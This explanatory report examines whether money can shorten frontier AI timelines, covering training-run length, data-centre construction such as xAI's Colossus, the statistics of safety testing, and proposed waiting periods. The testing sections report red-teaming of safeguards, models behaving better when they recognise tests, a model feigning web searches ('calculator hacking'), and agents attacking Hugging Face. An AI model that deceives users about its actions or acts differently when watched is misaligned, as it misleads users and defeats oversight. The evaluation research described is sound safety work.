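Epoch AI estimated that training time for frontier language models grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.3 to 1.5. It fitted a straight line to the logarithm of training time against publication date, using the 38 frontier models released since 2020 for which it had duration estimates. It counted a model as frontier if it was among the five largest by training compute when it came out.

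Broader samples show slower growth in the length of training runs. Epoch AI's 2024 study of whether training could keep growing until 2030 estimated that runs for notable models had lengthened by 20% a year since 2010. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, a 2023 student project mentored by Epoch AI, compared 95 runs and found no relation on average between a run's year and its length, although the longest run of each year tended to get longer. The lengthening therefore seems to be concentrated in the largest models.

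Epoch AI's figures imply that a typical frontier run took about three months in mid-2024 and would take more than seven months by the end of 2026, if the trend held. Developers seldom publish how long their runs take, so the 2026 figure is hard to check. When the students emailed AI researchers to ask how they chose the length of a run, many did not answer, and many of those who did said they could not reveal it.

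Spending on training runs grew much faster than their length. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* that the cost of training the largest models had multiplied by 2.4 each year since 2016. Poleg estimates in *The price of the frontier*, using Epoch AI's data up to July 2026, that the most expensive run cost roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's in 2023, which means costs grew by a factor of about two each year.

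This money could have shortened runs of a fixed size. ITPro's *$200 billion to build a data center?* reports on an Epoch AI study of 500 AI supercomputers, in which the number of chips and the performance of each chip both grew by a factor of 1.6 a year. Together, these increases made leading systems about 2.6 times as powerful each year. At that rate, Llama 3.1's 72-day run would take 28 days on an equivalent system a year later. But developers made their runs about four times as large each year, which outpaced the improvement in systems, and they made up most of the difference by training for longer.

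Training for longer also needs much less money at the start than adding chips. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware for GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, while the final training run used up only $40 million in electricity and lost hardware value. OpenAI could have doubled the computation by running the same chips for twice as long, for about another $40 million. Doubling it in the same time would have required another $800 million of hardware. OpenAI would have kept most of the value of those chips, but it would have needed the capital, a building, a power supply and other work for the chips afterwards.

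Asterisk's *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?* warned that without bigger data centres, technology companies would have to stretch training runs over several years.

### Why a run should end within about nine months

Beyond a certain length, a training run becomes uneconomic because chips and algorithms improve while it is under way, so a developer that starts later can overtake one that started too early. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) calculates the best length for a developer that has a fixed sum to spend on chips and wants the most computation by a fixed deadline.

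Suppose that the computing a dollar buys grows at a rate g per year, and that the run starts L years before the deadline. Then

useful computation ∝ L × e^(−gL)

The first factor rewards an early start, because the chips work for longer. The second penalises it, because the developer has to buy older chips. Waiting one more day makes the chips better by a fraction g/365 and costs one day out of 365 × L. The gain and the loss are equal when

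L = 1/g

Better algorithms have the same effect as better chips, so their growth rates add. In its update of this calculation, Epoch AI assumed that algorithms become three times as efficient each year and that the amount of computing a dollar buys grows by a factor of 1.35 each year. The continuous growth rate is therefore ln 3 + ln 1.35, or 1.10 + 0.30 = 1.40, and the best length of a training run is 1/1.40 = 0.715 years, or 8.6 months. Uncertainty in the growth rates gives a 90% range of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

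The formula also gives the penalty for choosing another length. In the table, every run ends on the same day.

| Start before the deadline | Useful computation, relative to the best | Extra chip budget needed to match the best |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 28% | 255% |
| 3 months | 67% | 49% |
| 6 months | 94% | 6% |
| 8.6 months | 100% | – |
| 12 months | 94% | 7% |
| 24 months | 46% | 116% |

Nine months is therefore the longest run worth paying for. Training for six months instead of 8.6 reduces a developer's useful computation by only 6%, and the later start leaves almost three more months for research to improve the training recipe.

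The answer depends heavily on what improves during the wait, as Sevilla and colleagues' results with the growth rates of 2022 show.

| What improves while the developer waits | Longest worthwhile run |
|---|---|
| Chips | 3.6 years |
| Chips and algorithms | 1.2 years |
| Chips and budgets | 9.1 months |
| Chips, algorithms and budgets | 6.5 months |
| Chips, algorithms and budgets, with new chips added during the run | 10.2 months |

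A growing budget is a strong reason to delay a training run if the developer must buy all its chips on the first day, but a weaker one if it can add chips during the run. The training recipe is harder to change partway through, so expected improvements in algorithms remain a reason to start later.

Epoch AI left growing budgets out of its update because it thinks developers can add chips during a run. But the last row of the table, which Sevilla and colleagues added in May 2026, shows that budgets still matter a little even then. Applying their new formula to the updated growth rates, with hardware spending rising 2.5 times a year as Cottier and colleagues found, lowers the limit from 8.6 months to about 6.8.

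Faster research would shorten training runs much further. If algorithms doubled in efficiency every month, as in Davidson's spreadsheet on retraining, L = 1/g would give a run of about six weeks.

The student project tested the theory against its 95 runs. The longest, in 2019, took six months, which was within every version of the limit except the strictest, then put at 5.4 months. But developers did not seem to be making the trade-off in the formula. The average run used a chip model that was two and a half years old, so it got about half the computing per dollar that it could have had. New chip models also arrive only every year or two, so starting slightly later would not have given most runs better chips. The data therefore support the limit but not the explanation for it. Most of the 95 runs were also far from the frontier.

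Sevilla replied that he still expected an upper bound of about a year to roughly hold. He thought that in practice developers mostly weigh how much a model is still improving against the attention and market share they lose by releasing it later.

Another weakness of the theory, which matters more for a developer in a hurry, is that it counts the full price of the chips against a single run, although they can do other work afterwards. As Sevilla and colleagues acknowledge, a developer that rents chips has good reason to wait until shortly before its deadline and then use a very large number of them for a short time. An owner with plenty of other work for its chips is in a similar position. The theory can explain why nobody trains for two years, but not why a rich developer would train for three months when it could finish in about three weeks with five times as many chips. A more likely explanation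 is that the developer cannot get that many chips in time.

### From rented chips to a new chip factory

A laboratory can get small amounts of computing power almost at once. As its needs grow, it has to order chips, then commission a data centre, and eventually pay for new chip factories. Epoch AI estimated the lead time at each scale in an essay based on figures up to mid-2025.

| What the laboratory has to do | Investment in computing | Lead time |
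|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | about none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory substantially | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Some rows in the table are based on known cases. Meta waited six months for an extra 10,000 A100 chips, and the developer Crusoe planned to bring its Texas campus to 1.2 gigawatts (GW) about two years after construction began. The times in other rows vary a lot from case to case. For example, Meta expected its Hyperion campus to take four to five years, well above the table's range.

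Epoch AI estimated from these figures that each tenfold increase in computing lengthens lead times by about a year, but it is not very sure of this. The essay's list of doubts instead gives eight months as the estimate and four months as a plausible alternative.

Part of the delay comes from investors' caution. Few would pay for a thousandfold expansion at once, so Epoch AI expects them to fund a tenfold expansion, wait to see what it earns, and then decide on the next. The lead times of successive expansions then add up. OpenAI's computing had been growing 2.2 times a year, a pace that would have produced a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Epoch AI put the date at around 2035 after accounting for growing lead times. An investor willing to order everything at once would avoid some of these waits but risk an enormous loss.

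A laboratory can avoid delays from these lead times by ordering far enough ahead. They are a much greater obstacle to one that suddenly wants to go faster than planned.

Later records of construction times are broadly in line with the table. Epoch AI tracks large American sites through satellite images and permits, and GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) reports that these sites take between just over a year and about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation. The dates behind these figures are partly estimates. When Epoch AI sees a finished roof, it assumes that the building will start operating 150 days later, unless cooling or power equipment is still missing. A site can also count as operating when only the first of several buildings is running.

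### Colossus

The best-known exception is Colossus, the data centre that Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024 to train its Grok models. NVIDIA, which supplied the chips and helped to build it, says construction took 122 days. According to R&D World, suppliers had quoted 18 to 24 months.

The 122 days probably began before the project became public. Fortune (2024) reported that xAI had chosen the site only in June, and 122 days from the start of June would end in October. But Fortune was already describing the finished cluster on 3 September. Even if the project took a month or two longer than 122 days, it was several times faster than usual.

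xAI saved time first by using things that already existed. It moved into an empty Electrolux appliance factory, so it did not have to put up a building. It also had a head start on chips, because it took some that Tesla, another of Musk's companies, had been due to receive. That shortened xAI's wait without adding any chips to the world's supply, and left Tesla with fewer.

The factory had only 15 megawatts (MW) of power. Epoch AI allows 1,700 watts for each H100, including cooling and other equipment, so 100,000 of them need about 170 MW. Normally xAI would have had to wait for a new substation before running the chips. Instead, it leased generators and rented about a quarter of the mobile cooling capacity in the United States, so that it could install and start the chips while work on the permanent supply continued. *xAI's Memphis Colossus*, by Introl, a company that sells data-centre services,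 reports that the first 150 MW substation took 97 days, compared with the usual two and a half years. xAI also added large Tesla batteries to the power supply.

With this equipment ready, xAI installed the computers quickly. NVIDIA reports that training began 19 days after the first rack of chips arrived. xAI then doubled the cluster to 200,000 chips in another 92 days.

xAI gained some of its speed by treating its gas turbines as portable, which let it run them at first without air permits. Shelby County, which includes Memphis, required permits only for generators that stayed in place for more than 364 days, according to gentic.news. After the local branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, threatened to sue under the Clean Air Act, xAI got permits for the 15 turbines it kept and took the others away. The US Environmental Protection Agency has required permits for large turbines,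 even in temporary use, since January 2026, so a developer that copied this method today would probably have to wait longer.

### What the hurry cost

Nobody has published what xAI would have paid for the same cluster on a normal schedule, so the price of each month saved is unknown. The value that chips lose while they wait to be used suggests how much a developer might reasonably pay to avoid a delay. Epoch AI puts the hardware for Colossus's second phase at nearly $10 billion. Cottier and colleagues estimate that chips lose about 28% of their value in the first year, because newer ones are better. If $10 billion of chips stood idle for their first year while engineers built a substation, they would lose about $2.8 billion in value, or nearly $8 million a day.

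By comparison, a second substation at Colossus cost $20 million, according to gentic.news. Spending $40 million on a faster substation would pay for itself if the chips started running three days sooner. This assumes the chips have already arrived. A developer that delayed its chip order would avoid the loss in value, but its model would still be late.

Rent also indicates how much a delay costs a data centre's owner. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing shows its AI infrastructure* reports that Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for computing from SpaceX, which now owns xAI's data centres. If a site earning that rent opened a month late, its owner would lose about $1.25 billion in revenue.

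Fast building may not have cost more. An early draft of the same filing gave a cost of $2.7 million per megawatt for the first two clusters at xAI's next site, Colossus 2, about a quarter of the industry benchmark. The low figure is plausible because converting a warehouse is quicker and cheaper than constructing a new building. But SpaceX was trying to attract investors, and it removed the figure from the final version. The figure also can't include the chips. Epoch AI estimates a total cost of $58 billion for Colossus 2 at 1,531 MW, or $38 million per megawatt.

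### The second attempt

xAI bought the warehouse for Colossus 2, its larger successor to Colossus, on 7 March 2025 and installed about 200 MW of cooling within six months, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis, cited in The Decoder's *Semianalysis says Colossus 2 puts xAI ahead of Meta and Anthropic*. Comparable clusters built by Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI took around 15 months, according to Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*.

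Again xAI used existing sites. It bought a former power plant across the state line in Mississippi, where regulators allowed it to run gas turbines for up to 12 months without a full permit. SemiAnalysis had thought the site could reach 1 GW three months after the first 200 MW, or about nine months after the purchase. But in January 2026, after Musk had claimed 1 GW, Epoch AI found only 350 MW of cooling and expected the site to reach 1 GW in May, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. That would be about 14 months after the purchase, still much less than the two to three years in Epoch AI's table.

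Turbine supply grew slowly even with plenty of money. xAI formed a joint venture with Solaris, which rents out power equipment, and the venture spent $112 million in the second quarter of 2025. Yet Solaris did not expect to have more than 1.1 GW of turbines running for xAI until the second quarter of 2027, according to SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2 first gigawatt datacenter*. Solaris appeared to be leasing generators from other companies to deliver sooner. The Next Web's *SpaceX's IPO filing reveals Musk's clean energy contradiction* reports that SpaceX has since disclosed plans to buy another $2.8 billion of gas turbines.

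Two projects by one company are not enough to draw a time-cost curve for data centres. Epoch AI's essay on lead times cites Colossus as a reason to doubt its own forecast, and notes that there is little evidence on how lead times respond to investment. A useful comparison would need several similar sites with known costs, some hurried and some not. The speed of Colossus also depended on resources that few other projects could have had at the same time, since at most four projects can each take a quarter of the country's mobile cooling.

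### What money can change within a year

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of its partner Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the second. The total computing power shipped doubled because the newer chips were also more powerful.

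The largest sites have grown at a similar pace. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power in one data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and by June 2026 the record for computing capacity had been doubling every seven months. The slowdown that Epoch AI predicted from longer lead times is not yet visible in these figures, but it could still come, since much of this capacity must have been ordered and begun a year or more earlier.

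A lack of money has not been the main obstacle either. In August 2026, Epoch AI concluded from Anthropic's expansion that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier computing. This could change, because the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026.

The equipment a rich laboratory can get quickly is mostly existing stock. The next table separates existing stock from new capacity, using lead times from Epoch AI and the examples from Memphis.

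| Limit | What one buyer can do within a year | What takes longer |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Rent or buy chips that exist or are already in production | Upgrading a chip factory (2 years) or building one (4 to 5 years) |
| Power | Lease turbines, buy batteries, reuse an old power plant | A large expansion of gas or solar power (3 to 5 years) |
| Grid connection | Generate power on site, or hurry a single substation | The usual wait for a substation (2.5 years in Memphis) |
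| Buildings | Convert a factory or warehouse | A very large new campus (2 to 3 years) |

In a 2024 study, Epoch AI expected power to be the first of these limits to take effect, followed by chips. It estimated that the power infrastructure for a training run in 2030 would cost about 40% as much as the chips. A developer could therefore afford its own power but would have to decide three to five years ahead. The most recent American power stations of more than 3 GW had taken about five years to build.

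The study found that two steps in chip production held back supply: advanced packaging, which joins the processor and its memory into a single unit, and the making of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds the processor. Paying more gets one buyer a larger share of what these factories already produce, but adds little to their output in the same year. Even at an existing chip factory, new manufacturing machines take 12 to 18 months to arrive, and engineers then have to install them and get them working reliably.

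Suppliers may not expand even if prices are high. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* points out that companies making turbines, transformers and copper wire have to recover the cost of a new factory over decades. At normal profit margins, they would build one only if they expected AI demand to last 10 to 30 years. A customer could overcome this reluctance by paying for the factory or guaranteeing its orders, but would still have to wait for it to be built. Skilled labour is also scarce, and the companies building data centres compete for the same workers.

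Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster* describes how xAI's three sites used existing buildings and their own gas power to avoid waiting for the electricity grid. This approach helps the first few developers most, because suitable old factories near a gas supply are limited, and when every developer wants to lease turbines, the price rises and some developers go without.

A laboratory can avoid construction by renting a site that another company has finished. Anthropic, for example, arranged to use Colossus 2 from June 2026. At its planned size, Colossus 2 would have the computing power of about 1.8 million H100s. According to Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formulas, a third of the site could complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about three weeks, if its owner were willing to move the customers already using it.

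## Records of testing before release

Extra chips can shorten testing as well as training, but they shorten some tests much more than others. With enough chips, a model can answer a thousand separate questions at the same time, whereas a trial in which people learn laboratory work still takes as long as the people need to learn it.

Business Standard describes how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were testing models in November 2026. Automated systems put prompts to a model and score its answers. In red-teaming, specialists try to get around the model's safeguards. Anthropic also recommends having a second model play the user through a whole conversation. Evaluators also give models long agent tasks and occasionally run trials with human volunteers.

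| Kind of test | What can run side by side | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Automated questions | Nearly everything | The slowest single answer |
| Simulated conversations | Separate conversations | The exchanges within one conversation |
| Long agent tasks | Separate attempts | The longest attempt |
| Red-teaming by specialists | Specialists working on different risks | Following up what one of them finds |
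| Trials with volunteers | Volunteers | Recruitment, then weeks of work |
| Retesting after a fix | Several candidate fixes | Diagnosis, retraining and a new round of tests |

Anthropic recommended simulated conversations in a paper of 13 November because a model may refuse a request at first but comply after several follow-up questions. If each exchange takes 40 seconds, a conversation of 20 exchanges takes about 13 minutes, no matter how many run in parallel. That would not delay a release. But an agent task can take hours or days because each action depends on the result of the previous one, as in a training rollout.

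Scoring a test can take longer than running it. If a person needs a minute to judge an answer, 300,000 answers take 5,000 hours, or two and a half working weeks for a team of 50. AI judges remove most of that wait but make mistakes of their own. Anthropic says they may rate an answer containing harmful information as safe because it also includes a warning.

### How many trials a rare failure needs

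Suppose that a model fails in a fraction p of cases. The chance that n independent trials all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, a laboratory needs so many trials that a model failing at that rate would pass them all only 5% of the time:

e^(−pn) = 0.05

n = ln 20 / p ≈ 3/p

To support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000, testers need about 300,000 trials without a failure. The table assumes that each trial takes five minutes and costs ten cents, but both figures are invented.

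| Failure rate to rule out | Trials without a failure | Cost | One at a time | 10,000 at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $300 | 10 days | 5 minutes |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | $30,000 | 2.9 years | 2.5 hours |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | $3 million | 285 years | 10 days |

Running test trials in parallel is the best case for spending money to save time, because renting many chips briefly costs no more than renting a few for longer. If each trial of an agent task took eight hours and cost $50, 300,000 trials would cost $15 million but could still finish in eight hours with enough chips.

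If a single trial fails, the laboratory needs about 474,000 trials in total to support the same claim. If its grader misses half of all failures, it needs twice as many trials. The trials also have to be independent and resemble real use. If a laboratory runs 1,000 prompts 300 times each, and each prompt either always or never causes a failure, the 300,000 trials give no more information about new prompts than running each prompt once. Even if none failed, the laboratory could rule out only failure rates above about 0.3%.

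### Failures that take weeks to appear

Parallel trials can replace a long test only if the risk does not change over time. Suppose an AI agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing something harmful on any given day, whether it started yesterday or a month ago. Running 30,000 agents for one day should then reveal about three failures, the same as running 1,000 agents for 30 days.

An agent that keeps notes on its work may go wrong only after three weeks of notes have built up. A one-day test would miss this failure, even with a million agents. The laboratory could run the agent faster, or start it with three weeks of artificial notes, which would work if they resembled the notes a real agent writes. Failures that depend on people would be harder to speed up, such as those that occur only after users gradually come to trust an agent with more important work.

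### Every fix starts another round

A test that finds a problem usually leads to more training and another test. Suppose evaluators need two days to diagnose a failure, engineers need five to retrain the model, and rerunning the tests takes one more day. Each fix has a 50% chance of working, and if it fails, the staff repeat all three steps.

| Approach | Expected time | Expected number of fixes trained |
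|---|---|---|
| One fix at a time | 16 days | 2 |
| One fix at a time, tests cut to an hour | 14 days | 2 |
| Three fixes at once | 9 days | 3.4 |
| Ten fixes at once | 8 days | 10 |

Speeding up the tests saves only two days, because most of each round is spent on diagnosis and training. Trying three fixes at once saves a week, provided their chances of success are independent. This follows the same logic as the air force's parallel prototypes and has the same kind of limit, since the total cannot fall below eight days, the length of one round, however many fixes are tried at once.

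One problem may hide another. If a bug makes an agent give up early, testers can't see what it would have done later until someone fixes the bug. Fixing two such problems takes at least two rounds, or 16 days. Each fix also changes the weights, so earlier test results come from a slightly different model. A cautious laboratory would repeat the 300,000 trials after each round, which would cost money but take little time. Repeating a trial with volunteers would be much slower.

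### Eight weeks with novices

AI companies and governments worry that a model could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus. Leading models outperform experts on some written biology tests, but a good score doesn't show whether a novice could use the answers in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial to test this.

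Researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. From 26 June to 22 August 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions, where they worked alone on five tasks. The tasks, which included growing cells and assembling DNA, together represented the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

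Only four people with AI and five without completed the three core tasks. AI seemed to help people grow cells. In the AI group, 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance. In an analysis planned after the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62.

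The trial was too small for tasks this hard. Hong and colleagues had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. At the success rate they saw in the internet group, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A standard sample-size formula suggests that an 80% chance would have required roughly 650 people, four times as many as took part. With enough benches and recruits, they could all have worked during the same eight weeks, so more spending could have made the result clearer but could not have produced it sooner.

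Paying participants to attend all day might have saved some time, since each had only 156 hours of sessions, about four working weeks. But cells need time to grow between steps, and novices need time to recover from failed attempts. Hong and colleagues suggest future trials may need to last longer so that more people can finish.

GPT-5 came out during the trial, and Claude Opus 4.1 joined the list of available models four days before the trial ended. The paper appeared on 18 February 2026, almost eight months after the first session. A company that ran such a trial on each finished model would delay every release by at least two months.

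The trial is more useful as an occasional check on faster tests. Written tests would have been more alarming than the laboratory results were. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. But the result provides little evidence about models from late 2026 or people who are better at using them, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as a worst case.

### From six months to less than a week

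OpenAI allowed six months for testing GPT-4, which it released in 2023. By April 2025 it was giving testers only days for its newer models, sometimes less than a week, according to a Financial Times report cited by City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) reports that the newspaper's sources, eight people familiar with the matter, described fewer resources as well as less time. OpenAI said it still prioritised safety, and pointed to automated tools and to tests on nearly finished models.

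The number of days alone can't settle this dispute. A company could finish in three days by using software to run the same tests that once took a team six months, or by dropping the slow tests and learning less about the model. To show which happened, records would need to list the tests run on each model, the number of trials in each test, the hours specialists spent, and whether they tested the final version.

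The limited public evidence suggests that companies have both sped up testing and left some of it out. Automation can explain why question sets finish sooner, but it can't shorten an eight-week trial with volunteers to a week. A company that allows only a week for testing has to omit such trials or run them on an earlier model. City AM reports that some OpenAI researchers thought the company was no longer testing rigorously for risks such as help with biological weapons. However, the sources were anonymous, and the few days of access given to testers may not include all the tests that OpenAI's staff had run on checkpoints.

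*OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (The New York Times, 2026) gives more direct evidence of haste. Months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, two employees wrote to executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees say the company added no new security measures. In the version of the article republished by DT Next, an OpenAI spokesman responds that the company takes such concerns seriously, has slowed some development and is strengthening security in research and testing.

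The employees complained about missing precautions, not about the number of days. Omitting those precautions may have lost OpenAI time overall, because its later halts in training probably took more time than better monitoring would have. But nobody has shown that better monitoring would have prevented the halts, and the one in September followed a separate incident in which newly added safeguards failed.

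Outside evaluators have sometimes had far longer than a week. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement), METR spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. Anthropic plans stricter security once AI doubles the pace of its own progress, and in August it had said it did not believe its models had reached that point. METR's best guess was that progress had become about twice as fast, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI accounted for most of the increase.

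This was an investigation of a company, so its length isn't directly comparable with the days OpenAI gave its testers, but it does show how quickly long assessments become outdated. The length of task that leading models can complete has doubled about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that pace, it grows by about 55% in 11 weeks. Including Anthropic's recent internal models also raised one estimate of the speed-up there from about 1.7 to 1.9, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

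### Replaying old conversations

Some failures used to become visible only after release, when millions of people began using a model in ways that nobody had thought to test. OpenAI has developed a way to look for them earlier. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, call it deployment simulation, and it has four main steps:

1. Take a random sample of real conversations with an earlier model, remove information that identifies the users, and cut each one off after one of the user's messages.
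2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and count how often each known kind occurs.
4. After release, count again in real conversations and compare.

The method replaces waiting with parallel work. Users produced the conversations over months, before the new model was ready. The new model writes only one reply to each conversation and can write all the replies at once.

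Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026, and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. For kinds of banned content whose real frequency had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the simulation correctly predicted whether the frequency would rise or fall 92% of the time. OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before, were right 54% of the time. Those tests don't measure other kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user. Across all tracked kinds, the simulation was right 84% of the time.

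Williams and colleagues fixed their predictions for GPT-5.4 before looking at the real frequencies, although they had updated their software after the model's release. On average, their simulation was no more accurate than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. Many frequencies had barely changed. Where they had changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, the simulation was more accurate than that assumption in eight of 11 cases.

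Williams and colleagues made their largest error in predicting what they call calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations for GPT-5.4, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the test software and the real product, which engineers may be able to fix. A simulation would have revealed the same behaviour before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to show it.

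Another weakness of ordinary tests is that a model may recognise them and behave better than usual. Running a test 300,000 times wouldn't fix this, because it would only give a more precise measure of how the model behaves when tested. When Williams and colleagues asked a model to tell tests from real use, it correctly identified at least 98.9% of ordinary tests and mistook only 5.4% of real conversations for tests. It judged simulated conversations to be tests about as rarely as real ones.

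This method is also likely to miss rare disasters. One that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Old conversations also can't include the new uses people will find for a more capable model. Since the new model writes just one reply, the simulation can't show how a user and a model would influence each other over the following weeks.

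Agents are harder to simulate because their actions depend on files and websites outside the conversation. Williams and colleagues used another model to generate the responses an agent's tools would have given, and tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used the company's programming agent. When the simulator had access to the original session, the right version of the code and records of past responses, a model shown a real session and a simulated one identified the real one no more often than chance. If such simulations prove reliable, evaluators could test agents on realistic work without giving them access to live systems.

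### When models outgrow the tests

METR measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Estimating it requires some tasks that the model can do and others that it can't, and by early 2026 evaluators were running out of tasks that models couldn't do. According to Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, but the true value could have been anywhere from 5 to 66 hours. In May, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and said that METR's tasks could not give reliable measurements beyond 16 hours.

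If a model solves almost all the hardest tasks, using more chips to run them another thousand times won't show how much harder a task it could manage. Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that this ceiling exists only because METR asks for 50% success, and that the existing tasks leave plenty of room to measure at 80% or 95%. He is right if the aim is to learn how far customers can rely on the model. But a model that succeeds at a dangerous task half the time may already be able to cause harm, so evaluators still need harder tasks.

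Somebody has to write those tasks, check that they can be solved and scored, and measure how long they take people. Suppose METR wants 20 tasks of 160 hours each, with three people attempting every task. At $150 an hour, the 60 attempts would cost $1.44 million. Even if 60 people all started at the same time, they would need four weeks at 40 hours a week, and ten times the budget would not shorten that.

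An organisation that plans ahead can keep this work from delaying a release, much as a laboratory can order its chips early. If time horizons keep doubling every four months, they will take about 13 months to grow from 16 hours to 160, which leaves time to prepare. The delay matters when tests have already fallen behind or models improve faster than expected.

Evaluators can also estimate how long a task would take instead of timing people. This saves weeks but makes the measurement less certain, and the pattern from short tasks is a poor guide to longer ones. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30, but above 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily with length. A tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 therefore added much less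 difficulty than one from 30 minutes to five hours. Fithian advises rechecking how human time relates to AI difficulty as longer tasks are added.

METR published a larger set of tasks on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America, some of the tasks would take people far longer than the old ones, and others have no clear right answer. In one new task, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. To speed up testing, an evaluator with a large budget can already pay AI agents to run and score tests, but for now it seems to need people to invent good ones.

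## Waiting periods set by rule, and simulations of their effect

Faster tests save time only if the developer is allowed to act on the results immediately. A waiting period holds a model back for a fixed number of days, so the delay is as long as the testing or the waiting period, whichever is longer.

In the invented twelve-month schedule, training ends at month 10.5, and testing and release take the remaining month and a half. A 60-day wait starting when training ends would run alongside those steps and delay the release to month 12.5. Even if extra spending cut testing and release to a single day, the model would still come out at month 12.5.

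Several recent proposals would restrict a company's internal use of a new model rather than its release, because internal use starts earlier. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) reports that Anthropic had Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that a model can do harm before release through internal use, or if someone steals its weights. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against delaying a release unless the company also delays development and internal use.

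### Who waits, and what the wait blocks

An executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 asks companies to voluntarily give the US government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of hacking ability. The 30 days come before the company gives the model to "trusted partners", selected firms given early access.

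The review under the order can last at most 30 days, and a company can run its own tests during that time, so the order need not add any delay. OpenAI submitted its Astra model, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the process "productive", according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. But neither side has to publish the results or confirm that a review took place, so outsiders can't check how long reviews take.

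In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes a law that would set a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models. A company would have to wait a minimum period, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself, which exempts safety work.

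A much longer version, from the group behind the AI 2027 forecast, the AI Futures Project, would let companies do AI research only with AI systems trained at least nine months earlier. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) quotes that idea and proposes a shorter wait that an outsider could check. A developer would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of a checkpoint's exact weights. For a set number of days afterwards, the developer's staff could use that checkpoint only for safety testing. An auditor could later inspect the weights in use and tell from the hash whether they had been through the waiting period.

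| Rule or proposal | Who waits | What the wait blocks | Length |
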